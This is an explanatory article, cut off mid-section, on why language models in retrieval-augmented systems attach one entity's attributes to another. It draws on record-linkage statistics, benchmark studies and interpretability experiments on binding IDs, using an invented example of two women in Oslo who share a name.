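# Why language models attach one entity's attributes to another when combining sources

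## What misbinding is and where in the process it can arise

Misbinding is an error in which a language model gives one entity an attribute that belongs to another. An entity is a particular person, organisation, drug or place, and an attribute is anything a source ascribes to it, such as a job, a date or a criminal conviction. The error is a particular hazard in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches for passages and a model writes an answer from them. The answer can be false even when every passage is accurate, because the model can attach a true fact about one entity to another.

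Take an invented example. A user asks an assistant for a short profile of Anna Berg, a cardiologist in Oslo. The search returns four snippets, which are short passages cut from longer documents:

- "Dr Anna Berg, a consultant cardiologist, runs the heart-failure clinic."
- "Dr Berg and Jonas Lind worked together until last year, when Lind moved to Bergen."
- "The property developer Anna Berg has bought two warehouses on the Oslo waterfront."
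- "The city fined Anna Berg of Oslo 400,000 kroner."

Oslo has two Anna Bergs, the cardiologist and the developer, and the developer paid the fine. The newspaper article behind the last snippet states this in its opening paragraph, which the snippet leaves out. A third Anna Berg, a famous novelist with a major prize, appears in none of the snippets but often in the model's training text.

If the finished profile mentions a fine, the model has made an identity error by treating snippets about two women as snippets about one. Specialists in record linkage, the matching of records across databases, would call this a false match. If the profile says Berg moved to Bergen, the model has made a pairing error. The snippet names Berg and Lind as two distinct people, but the model attached Lind's move to Berg. If the profile gives the cardiologist the novelist's prize, the error is an intrusion from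 training, because the prize came from another entity in the training data and not from the snippets.

Plain fabrication is different, because the attribute belongs to no one. An example would be the profile giving Berg a fellowship in Toronto when no source anywhere had reported anyone holding one. The type of error affects whether checking the profile against the snippets will catch it. The checker will find no mention of Toronto or a prize, and will see that it was Lind who moved to Bergen. But the claim about the fine will pass, because it appears explicitly in the snippets with the right name and city.

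The cause of a false sentence isn't always clear from its wording, either. A model might distinguish the two Anna Bergs and still attach one's fine to the other. That would be a pairing error, but the resulting sentence would be identical to one produced by the identity error. And a checker who sees only the snippets can't tell whether the prize is the novelist's or invented.

Published studies report errors that correspond to all three causes. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested search systems for company data. When asked about a Monica Lozano, a system that turned questions into database queries listed companies belonging to Mariano and Santiago Lozano as hers. It had matched on the name because the question included no other identifying detail. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) rechecked a collection of RAG answers that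 others had already marked up for errors, and it reports something close to a pairing error. One source described an illness affecting 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. The answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew, using the total as the number of passengers. The same paper attributes 286 of its 3,540 newly found errors (8.08%) to interference from the model's prior knowledge. That label seems to cover any outside knowledge, so probably only some of the 286 are intrusions from another entity.

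Misbinding is easiest to distinguish from fabrication in pictures, where every possible owner of a wrong attribute is visible. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 524 images with groups of three to six similar objects and asked, for instance, for the colour of the leftmost car. They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the group, and as hallucination if it matched none of them. Misbinding was the more common error in six of the seven models, at between 9.31% and 34.01% of all questions. In about four in five misbindings, the attribute came from an object immediately next to the right one. Picking another object at random in groups this small would select a neighbour about three times in five, so adjacency has a smaller effect than the raw figure suggests. How far these results carry over to text is an open question, but they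 show that an overall accuracy score can hide many errors in which a real attribute is assigned to the wrong owner.

### What each step of retrieval can lose

A RAG system cuts its documents into searchable pieces before anyone asks it a question. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model processes as units), which splits text mid-thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey of such systems. Because writers tend to introduce their subject once and then use pronouns and short forms, a piece may not identify whom or what it describes. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804", separated from the earlier paragraph that named Napoleon. Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, has a sentence that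 says a company's revenue grew by 3% but names neither the company nor the quarter.

In those two sentences, any reader can see from "he" or "the company" that a name is missing. The snippet about Berg's fine is arguably worse, because it gives a name but not the title or occupation that would distinguish one Anna Berg from the other. A reader who had never heard of the developer wouldn't notice the omission.

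*Context is Gold* tested how much a missing name hurts search. The researchers took documents about football, split into pieces, and had a language model remove each document's subject from every piece but the first. A standard search model then scored 19.1 out of 100 for ranking the right piece near the top. The same model scored 54.6 when it processed each whole document before the split, so that each piece's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its meaning in the search) included some of the surrounding context. Because the researchers removed the names deliberately, these scores don't measure how often names go missing in ordinary documents.

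That repair also helps only the search. The context is in the embedding, while the text of the piece still reads "He became emperor in 1804". *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) shows why this matters for the reranker, a second model that reads the search results and re-sorts them. With the search results held fixed, adding a short written note to each piece on where it came from raised the quality of the final ranking from 0.731 to 0.814 on a scale of 0 to 1. The same should apply to the model that writes the answer, which also reads text and never sees the embeddings, so it lacks the name unless someone adds it to the text.

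In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had one language model replace pronouns and abbreviations with full names, then gave the rewritten passages to seven small models. On one set of reading questions every model improved, one of them from 0.40 to 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions the scores hardly changed. Because the results differed so much, the rewriting may have changed more than the pronouns and abbreviations, but one would expect full names to improve scores.

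When a question arrives, the system compares it with the stored pieces by shared words, by closeness of meaning, or by both. Neither method separates namesakes well, because the name "Anna Berg" in a question matches the same name in a stored piece, whichever woman the piece is about. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tested four search components on questions about people and things that share a name. For a question about what instrument Abe Lincoln plays, one of them ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's page sixth. On questions about people, the best of the four ranked the right page first 77.1% of the time for the most popular bearer of a name and 59.1% of the time for the others. Newer systems may well do better, but practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in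 Industry* (2025) still described how hard it can be to tell whether two entries concern one entity or merely have similar names.

A search can also return the right kind of document about the wrong entity. Hou and Chen give the example of a financial table that was separated from its heading, which gave the company and year, when the document was split into pieces. The search may then return a similar table from another company, and a later step could not detect the mistake from the table itself.

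Dates are easy to lose in the same way, and a date can settle identity as well as a title can. If the fine dates from 1996, when the cardiologist was still at school, it isn't hers. The date may well be on the original page, but assistants often don't open it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results and found that they answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening a page, depending on the model. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so differences in question difficulty may explain part of that gap. An outdated fact about the right person is not misbinding, but a missing date can cause both errors.

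Many systems then prune or summarise the search results before adding them to the model's prompt, usually one snippet after another. Pruning can also remove details that distinguish two people. If the question is whether Anna Berg has ever paid a fine, a filter that keeps only relevant sentences will keep the fine and drop the warehouses. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors in research assistants to the step that caused them, uses the label "snippet missing context" for extracts that their source document does not fully support. The Oslo snippet would not get this label, because the newspaper article does support it.

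Once the snippets are in the prompt, the model has to determine how many people they describe. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a thousand cases in which the texts concern different entities with the same name. The right response is to point out the shared name and cover each entity. By the researchers' measure, whichever text came first contributed 69.0% to the answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, where an even split would have been about a third. Larger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew on the texts more evenly, though still not equally. A profile of "Anna Berg" may therefore start from the wrong woman if the developer's snippet comes first.

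Writing adds further risks because the model now merges several sources into continuous prose. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested assistants on extracting specified content from one named scientific paper and found failure rates of 72% to 91%. The researchers attributed these failures to models combining text from several sources based on how well it fitted the topic, with little regard for which paper the user had asked about. Many of the failures were simpler, with the assistant returning the paper's abstract instead of the requested passage. Citations might let a reader catch such mixing, but they are incomplete. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) studied four major platforms and found that most claims were grounded in the search results, but some relied on results the answer never cited and others had no visible support.

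In newer systems, these steps no longer run once in a fixed order. Tang and colleagues describe agents, which are models that choose what to search for next based on what they have already found. An early identity error could then reinforce itself. A model that has already merged the two women might search for "cardiologist Anna Berg fine", and would presumably interpret the results as being about one person.

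### Binding inside the model

Psychologists and cognitive scientists studied this kind of error long before language models existed. Someone who sees a red square and a blue circle must register not only two colours and two shapes but also that the square is the red one, which is known as the binding problem. The psychologist Anne Treisman showed that people who glimpsed coloured shapes for a fifth of a second sometimes reported a green triangle when the green shape had been a circle. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a version of the problem to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with neural networks. If a network represents "John loves Mary" only by activating its units for John, Mary and loving together, it can't distinguish that from "Mary loves John". Paul Smolensky replied with a method that gives each item a vector and each role (lover, beloved)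 another vector, multiplies each item's vector by its role's vector, and adds up the products. If the role vectors are linearly independent, one can recover from the sum which item filled which role.

Modern language models don't have Smolensky's scheme built in, so they have to learn some way of binding during training. These models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer updates this vector in turn, and a mechanism within the layers called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. To write correctly about where Berg works now, the model needs attention to draw on the right part of the snippets, but "Bergen" appears only a few words away from her name.

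A model's weights are the numbers fixed during training, and they hold what the model learned then, including the novelist's prize. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each prompt, such as those in the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that a pairing which exists only in the prompt must be in the activations, since the weights cannot contain it. A pairing error is therefore a failure in what the model computed for that prompt, while an intrusion from training brings in material from the weights.

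To find out which activations do the work, Feng and Steinhardt used a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a second text with different people and countries.
3. Copy the activations at a single place, say the first country, from the second run into the first, and hold everything else as it was.
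4. Ask where Alice lives.

If the answer changes from Paris to the capital of the new country, the activations at that place were carrying Alice's attribute. Because the experimenter changed only one thing, the result is evidence of causation, not just correlation. Feng and Steinhardt used experiments like this to find binding IDs, internal tags that an entity and its attribute share.

Finding the right information in a model's activations is weaker evidence, because the model may not use it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, had a model process descriptions of several characters in a row and found that the activations for each character also contained the previous character's traits. When they asked which character had a given trait, the model did not use that second copy. So a model may have the correct pairing in its activations and still write that Berg moved to Bergen.

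## Record-linkage theory: how records of two entities come to be joined

Deciding whether two texts about "Anna Berg" concern the same woman is a problem of record linkage. Researchers were already using computers to solve this kind of problem in the 1950s, with birth and marriage certificates. The mathematics of record linkage shows how strongly the details in two texts support joining them, and why a shared name is such poor evidence when the texts were found by searching for that name.

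In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues linked 34,138 births registered in British Columbia to 114,471 marriages, as part of a plan to study hereditary disease in families. They couldn't require perfect agreement, because names, ages or birthplaces disagreed in about a tenth of the genuine links. Instead, they had the computer weight each agreement by how often it would occur by chance. A birth and a marriage record that both listed the husband's birthplace as Switzerland and the wife's as New Zealand were therefore much more likely to be linked than a pair that listed British Columbia for both spouses, other details being equal.

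### Weights and thresholds

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, gave this method the mathematical form that statisticians still use. Each field that the two records have in common, such as surname or city, has two probabilities:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same entity. Misspellings and house moves keep it below 1.
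- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different entities. It measures coincidence.

Agreement on a field adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, called the match weight, where m is the probability that the field agrees if the records match and u is the probability that it agrees if they don't. Disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each added point doubles the odds that the records match, so ten points multiply the odds by about a thousand. A rare surname has a low u, so agreement on it adds a lot to the score. A field missing from either record adds nothing, because the model assumes that gaps are equally common whether or not the records match.

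Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. If two records belong to different people, sharing a surname must not make them more likely to share an address. Relatives break this rule. Newcombe and colleagues had trouble with cases where two brothers had married two sisters, because both couples had the same pair of surnames.

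The linker compares each pair's total score with two thresholds. A pair above the upper threshold counts as a link, a pair below the lower one counts as a non-link, and a person examines the pairs in between. The linker sets the thresholds by choosing tolerable rates of false matches (the share of different-entity pairs that are joined) and missed matches (the share of same-entity pairs left apart). Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for the person to examine. As *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains, their rule is a likelihood ratio test, a standard way of choosing between two hypotheses.

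Human review is slow, and reviewers make mistakes. Seminar slides entitled *Record Linkage* compare ways of running a large matching job. Working without a computer, 3,000 clerks took six months, and the false match rate was 5%. In 1990, when a computer made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks took six weeks and the false match rate was 0.2%. Better data may account for some of the improvement. A RAG system usually has no human reviewers, and the nearest equivalent would be to ask the user which Anna Berg they mean.

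Without a reviewer, the two thresholds become one, and every pair is classed as a link or a non-link. Raising that threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which simulates a census compiled from official registers, keeps false matches to a minimum, as is customary in German official statistics. By contrast, OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges public lists of people and companies under sanctions, sets its threshold low to catch every possible match, and its analysts then remove the wrong ones (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, *OpenSanctions Pairs*, 2026).

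For an unsupervised system that writes profiles, the German policy seems better. A missed match would leave a true fact about the cardiologist out of her profile, whereas a false match would add a fine she never paid. *AutoOntic* (2026), a system that uses a language model to build databases from text, seems to favor the same approach. Its prompt states that "a wrong merge destroys two entities permanently", while a missed merge leaves both intact.

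Only better evidence reduces false links and missed links at the same time. When Newcombe and colleagues added the couples' ages to the comparison, false links fell from 1.2% to 0.23%, and links missed for lack of identifying detail fell from 0.2% to 0.05%.

### The two Anna Bergs in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a search draws equally on five women called Anna Berg and returns two snippets that both name Anna Berg and place her in Oslo. Before we compare any details, the odds that the snippets concern the same woman are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

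For the name, let m be 0.95 and let u in the general population be 0.02. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, a weight of about 5.6. For the city, let m be 0.8 and u be 0.1, so agreement multiplies the odds by 8, a weight of 3. The final odds are 0.25 × 47.5 × 8 = 95 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. That looks like more than enough to report the fine in the cardiologist's profile.

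But this calculation is wrong because the search fetched both snippets by name, so even snippets about different women will nearly all contain "Anna Berg". That puts u for the name nearer 0.90 than 0.02, and agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The final odds are then about 2.1 to 1, or 68%, and a system that joined every such pair would be wrong about one time in three. Using 0.02 counts the name twice, once in selecting the snippets and again in comparing them.

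One more detail, such as a birth year, can greatly change the odds of a match. If birth year has an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.02, conflicting years multiply those odds by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05.

| Evidence | Probability of one woman, with u for the name at 0.02 | Probability of one woman, with u for the name at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | 20% | 20% |
| Name agrees | 92% | 21% |
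| Name and city agree | 99% | 68% |
| Name and city agree, birth year missing | 99% | 68% |
| Name and city agree, birth year conflicts | 83% | 10% |
| Name and city agree, birth year agrees | over 99.9% | 99% |

If u (the probability that records of different entities agree on a field) is right, the birth year is enough to confirm or rule out a match. With the wrong u, the match still looks likely even when the birth years conflict. A missing year leaves the score unchanged, which is why a cut-off snippet is so harmful, since the score doesn't show that the full article would have given a different answer.

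Even 68% may be too high for the Oslo profile. The user asked about a cardiologist in Oslo, so the search probably favoured pages that mention the city. If half the pairs of pages about different women agree on Oslo, u for the city rises to 0.5 and the probability falls to about 30%.

### Searching by name is blocking

Linkage specialists create this situation on purpose. Fellegi and Sunter point out that comparing every pair of records across two files of 100,000 each would require ten billion comparisons. Linkers therefore compare only records that agree on an easily computed key, such as a code for how the surname sounds. They call this blocking, and a web search for "Anna Berg" does much the same thing.

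Blocking never compares records with different keys, so it misses any true matches between them. For example, it would miss an article that refers to the cardiologist by her maiden name. Within a block, agreement on the key gives almost no information about whether two records match, and the odds of a match are also different. When blocking has removed most of the non-matches, Fellegi and Sunter advise basing the odds on the proportion of matches among the pairs actually compared. The example's odds of 1 to 4 follow this advice because they refer to snippets that the search has already fetched.

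The pairs of different entities that remain after blocking are the hard ones to tell apart. In the OpenSanctions data, Smith and colleagues found that such pairs agreed exactly on an average of 3.73 fields, compared with 4.71 for true matches. One pair is two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national identity numbers and different fathers, and one lives in Lahore and the other in Attock. OpenSanctions' own matching software still scored the pair at 0.98, close to the maximum.

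Low starting odds are also realistic for some names. For the dataset *Namesakes* (Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues, 2021), researchers searched a news archive for names that several Wikipedia articles share, and kept 1,000 mentions. Of these, 276 referred to an entity in their Wikipedia collection and 724 to something else with the same or a similar name. The researchers chose the names for their ambiguity, so the proportion would be quite different for an unusual name.

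### How errors multiply and chain

A system that gathers more snippets has more chances to make a false match. Suppose half the snippets are about the cardiologist and half about the developer. A false match can arise only in a pair with one snippet about each woman. Ten snippets contain 25 such pairs, and forty contain 400. If each pair has a 1% chance of a false match, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one is 22% with ten snippets and 98% with forty. Real errors aren't independent, since one missing detail can cause errors in many comparisons, so the true chances are probably lower, though they would still rise with the number of snippets.

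Larger files also produce more spurious links because more of the people in them share a name, according to *Regression with linked datasets subject to linkage error*, Wang, Ben-David and colleagues' review of the statistics of false matches. Newcombe and colleagues expected the number of spurious links to grow in direct proportion to the size of the marriage file they searched.

A single false match can produce many others because linkers usually group matched pairs by transitive closure, which means that if record A matches B and B matches C, they also join A to C. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives the example of three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. One is in Portland, one is in Seattle, and the third has too little detail to tell which city it belongs to. The third record matches both of the others, so the linker merges the two restaurants without comparing them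 directly.

The snippet about the fine could likewise link the two women in Oslo, since it fits both. Comparing them directly would show that one is a heart specialist and the other a property developer, which is at least a reason to doubt that they are the same person. Linking each of them to the snippet instead would skip that comparison and merge them into one person with two careers.

According to *Entity Resolution in Practice*, chained joins are safe when more than 90% of a matcher's links are correct, and they produce giant false clusters when fewer than half are. These thresholds come from practical experience with one system and may differ elsewhere. *TransClean* (2025) adds that chaining causes the most trouble when the records come from many sources, as they usually do in a web search.

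Linkers can break the chain in several ways. They can compare each record only with a single representative of the group, but *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) notes that this leaves too many true matches apart. They can also judge each link by the links around it. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) tried this on several datasets, including records of people with HIV. The method found many more of the true matches than transitive closure did, while the share of links that were correct rose only slightly from an already high level. The paper observes that a lone link between two dense clusters is probably a mistake that joins two different people.

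No one has shown which of these procedures most resembles how a language model reads. If a model checks each snippet only against the woman in the question, the number of comparisons grows with n, not n². But a model that updates a profile as it reads may be closer to Swoosh, a family of methods that merge two matching records and then compare the merged record with all the others. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* points out that this can create matches that no single source record supports. For example, once the draft profile describes a cardiologist who paid a fine, another article about the developer's fine will seem to fit it.

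### What false matches do to statistics

A false match in a profile is a false statement about someone. In a large linked file, false matches also distort the statistics in a way that is hard to see. Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan analysed this problem in 1965, and Scheuren and Winkler built on their work in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched* (1993).

Suppose a researcher links income records to health records in order to study how income, X, varies with blood pressure, Y. In a share λ of the linked records, the blood pressure belongs to a stranger drawn at random from the same population. Call the blood pressure in the linked file Z, and write E for an average. The true covariance, which measures how far income and blood pressure vary together, is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. The measured covariance follows in four steps:

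1. In the correct links, a share 1 − λ of the file, the average of X times Z is E[XY].
2. In the false matches, a share λ, the stranger's blood pressure is unrelated to X, so the average of X times Z is E[X]E[Y].
3. Over the whole file, E[XZ] = (1 − λ)E[XY] + λE[X]E[Y].
4. The average of Z is still E[Y], because the strangers come from the same population. Subtracting E[X]E[Y] from both sides leaves Cov(X, Z) = (1 − λ)Cov(X, Y).

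If 10% of the links are false, the measured covariance is 90% of the true one. The slope of a regression line shrinks by the same factor, because the incomes haven't changed. A researcher who knows λ can correct the slope by dividing it by 1 − λ. Wang and colleagues show that mismatches do the most harm, relative to a correctly linked file, when the true relationship is strong.

The same would happen to a database of model-written profiles. If someone used a model to profile ten thousand doctors and then studied which specialties attract the most fines, random identity errors would make the specialties look more alike than they are. The result would look plausible, so the errors could go unnoticed.

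But the formula assumes the strangers are random, and Scheuren and Winkler doubted that this would ever hold in practice. It doesn't hold for a search by name, which mixes people up with their namesakes. Namesakes often share a nationality or a mother tongue, and because first names go in and out of fashion, they may also be close in age. If the covariance between X and the namesake's attribute is c instead of zero, the measured covariance becomes (1 − λ)Cov(X, Y) + λc. When c has the same sign as the true covariance, the relationship shrinks less than the simple formula predicts. The individual errors would also be more plausible, and therefore harder for a reader to catch.

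Later statisticians relaxed the assumption. *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* (Lahiri and Larsen, 2005) derives an unbiased estimate of the slope when the probability that each pair of records belongs together is known. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) deals with mismatches that depend on the outcome. In its simulated example, about 30% of the records are mismatched, and those with high values are the most likely to be mismatched. Profiles could have a similar problem if dramatic facts, such as fines and convictions, appear in more snippets than dull ones.

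False matches can also create a relationship where there was none. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* gives the example of linking a survivor to a death record.

### How often linkage goes wrong, and for whom

Health researchers can measure linkage errors when some of the records also carry a reliable identity number. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* used the records of children in intensive care to check the method that links hospital records in England. The false match rate was 0.2% and the missed match rate was 4.1%. Missed matches made some returning patients look like new ones, so the measured readmission rate was 3.8% too low. In Scotland, *Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations* matched 94.0% of census records to a health record. Its false match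 rate, estimated from a subset of the data, was at most 0.08%.

Those false match rates are very low, but they come from structured records with several identifying fields. Snippets rarely contain that much identifying information, so the rates are little help in estimating how often a language model will confuse two people.

Linkage errors also affect some groups more than others. Harron, Doidge and colleagues report in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* that linkage often misses people in more vulnerable groups. In the Scottish study, the match rate was 83.1% for people recorded as "Other ethnic group". *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* found that white psychiatric patients in south London were more likely to be matched than those of any other recorded ethnicity.

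*Data Linkage*, a systematic review, found lower linkage rates for minorities in only seven of 14 studies and no difference in five. In one Australian study, Australian-born mothers had the lower rates because more of them gave birth in private hospitals that didn't record full names. The quality of record-keeping seems to explain much of the pattern. Of 14 studies that compared hospitals or regions, 13 found differences between them.

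Almost all of this evidence concerns missed matches, whereas an identity error in a profile is a false match. People who share their names with many others should be the most exposed to false matches. In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues reported that nearly 80% of the surname pairs in their marriage file, after sound-coding, occurred only once. But one pair of East Indian names occurred in about 100 marriages, because custom passed one name from mother to daughter and the other from father to son. The surname pair therefore did little to identify those couples. Language models would probably confuse people more often in communities with few distinct names, though the health studies don't test this.

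### Language models as record matchers

This theory may carry over only partly to language models. Linkage software calculates a weight for each field, while a language model has no such explicit step and reads paragraphs that aren't divided into fields. The theory is most reliable as a standard for what the evidence supports. If two snippets fit one woman as well as they fit two, no reader, however capable, can tell which is right.

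*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests language models on historical figures from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with identical names. Given only the names, all five models scored zero out of five. When they also saw evidence from the historical sources, such as dates and family ties, they judged every case correctly except one, which a model declined to decide. With so few pairs the exact scores mean little, but the contrast suggests that the models had failed because they lacked these details.

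Software built on the Fellegi-Sunter model does badly on ordinary prose. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested two such programs, fastLink and Splink, against a new method that uses pre-trained language models to find and rank likely matches. On North Carolina voter records with names and birth years, all the methods linked nearly every voter correctly. On paragraphs, such as summaries of bills to be matched with the bills, the two older programs found almost no matches, because they compare text letter by letter and long passages look equally different by that measure. They would also rate "Robert" and "Roberta" as nearly identical, and "Robert" and "Bob" as quite different.

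The older programs still did better than the new method in one version of the voter test, where a fifth of the voters had no true match and each method used its built-in cutoff. This matters for RAG because a search will generally return something even when no page about the right person exists.

Smith and colleagues ran the largest direct test of language models as matchers, using pairs of records from the sanctions lists. The overall scores were high, with GPT-4o reaching 98.95% on a measure that combines precision and recall. But 77% of the pairs were true matches, so these scores hide how the models did on the rest. The table below shows the results recalculated separately for pairs of different entities and pairs of the same entity.

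| Matcher | Different entities joined | Same entity left apart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' own software | 62% | under 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

About a third of the benchmark's pairs are secondary records that OpenSanctions merged automatically, all of them true matches, so the last column probably makes the matchers look better than they are. The middle column avoids this problem because analysts judged every pair of different entities. Small models joined between 29% and 49% of those pairs. The stronger models joined far fewer, and newer ones may do better still. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest false matches in the table but missed the most true ones. It received the same instructions as the other models, so each model in effect applies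 its own threshold for declaring a match, which nobody chose.

The instructions themselves favoured joining, because they told the models to look for conflicts, treat missing fields as normal, and answer "same entity" unless they found proof of a difference. This rule is sensible when 77% of the pairs are true matches, but it would be likely to cause identity errors with snippets fetched by name, where the starting odds of a match might be 1 to 4. The snippet about the fine contains nothing that conflicts with the cardiologist's details, so the rule would assign the fine to her.

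Language models can also give too much weight to the feature used to select two records for comparison. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, used Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet to judge 372 pairs of author names that might belong to the same person. Every pair had the same surname and first initial and at least two co-authors in common. The models agreed on only 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident of a match for seven pairs, but one of those matches was wrong. The models joined Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, whose given names are clearly different, because they had co-authors in common. Since the study had selected only pairs with shared co-authors, sharing them was weak evidence of a match within the set, just as a matching name is weak evidence among the results of a search for that name.

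The models therefore make the kind of mistakes the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that they calculate anything like m and u. In these tests, the models were also asked directly whether two records matched. A model writing a profile isn't asked this, and it may never check whether there is a second Anna Berg. If so, matching tests could underestimate the error rate in ordinary use.

A false match might also lead a model to add wrong details from its training data, if it treats the Anna Berg in the snippets as the novelist in that data. Linkage studies compare written records with each other, so they provide no evidence about this.

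Record-linkage theory can't explain pairing errors either. Each row in a database describes one person, so its attributes are already attached to their owner. Linkage only determines which rows describe the same person. Any matching program would keep Berg and Lind apart because their names are so different, but a model can still attribute his move to her.

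## Causal experiments with few entities: how models mark which attribute belongs to whom

To write correctly about Berg and Lind, a model has to keep track of which of them moved to Bergen. Researchers study how models handle such pairings in much simpler texts, usually with two to seven entities and one-word attributes, where they can change one activation at a time and see exactly which answer changes.

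### Alice, Bob and the binding ID

Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their experiments on the texts about Alice and Bob, who live in the capitals of France and Thailand. They mainly used LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023.

They hypothesized that the model labels each pair with an abstract binding ID. On this account, the activations at "Alice" hold her name and ID 0, and those at "France" hold the country and ID 0. Bob and Thailand both get ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's ID, so the activations at "Thailand" don't need to contain Bob's name.

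One prediction of this hypothesis is factorizability, meaning that the activations at a word should contain only that word and its ID. Replacing them should therefore change one fact and leave the others alone. The patching experiment described earlier supports this prediction, since replacing the activations at France changed the answer about Alice but not the one about Bob. When the researchers also replaced those at Alice's name, the model associated the new name with the new country. Asked about Alice, it gave the possible answers roughly equal probability.

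The other prediction is position independence, meaning that if the model matches IDs, the activations' positions in the text shouldn't matter. LLaMA applies position afresh in every layer, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names' activations until they had swapped. A model that matched by position would then have put Alice in Bangkok, but the answers hardly changed.

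Sliding the countries made whichever country appeared later slightly more probable, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it when calculating accuracy by subtracting each country's median score across questions. This is reasonable for studying what the activations contain, but deployed models don't get this correction, so the scores below may overstate accuracy in ordinary use.

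### Exchanging the tags

Feng and Steinhardt next asked what form the ID takes. They proposed that the model simply adds a tag, which is itself a vector, to the vector for the word:

- activation at a name = vector for the name + bₖ
- activation at a country = vector for the country + cₖ

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The tags b₀ and c₀ aren't the same vector, but they work as a matching pair. If the proposal is right, one can move a country from one person to the other by arithmetic:

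1. Average the activations at the first country over many texts, do the same for the second country, and subtract. The individual countries average out, which leaves c₁ − c₀. (Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples.)
2. Add this difference to the activations at "France". The sum is the vector for France + c₀ + (c₁ − c₀), or the vector for France + c₁.
3. Subtract the same difference at "Thailand", which leaves the vector for Thailand + c₀.
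4. Ask where Alice lives. Her tag is still b₀, which now matches Thailand.

The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original text.

| What the researchers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Country tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Name tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both kinds of tag | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Country tags, using random vectors of the same length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

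Scores near zero mean that the model consistently favoured the other person's city, so the intervention caused a pairing error. If the model had only lost the pairing, it would have scored about 0.50. Exchanging both kinds of tag restores the original answers because each name again matches its own country. Random vectors of the same size have no effect, which shows that the direction of the change matters.

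The model also uses the exchanged pairing when it reasons. In a harder version, the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asked for one person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B's accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Exchanging one kind of tag cut both scores to about 0.25, and exchanging both kinds brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77. A pairing error of this sort in a profile would therefore spread beyond one sentence, because anything the model inferred from the wrong pairing would be wrong too.

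Another variation used three-part facts, such as that Carol from Italy likes arts. In some of the texts, both people were called Carol and could be told apart only by country. The model answered every question about these texts correctly, and swapping the tags reversed its answers as cleanly as before. The tags therefore still work when two people share a name, as long as the text puts a distinguishing detail beside each mention, which the snippet about the Oslo fine doesn't do.

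### How general the tags are

If the tags are abstract, they should work outside the task that produced them. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took three-person texts about capitals and replaced the differences between the pairs' tags with differences estimated from other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

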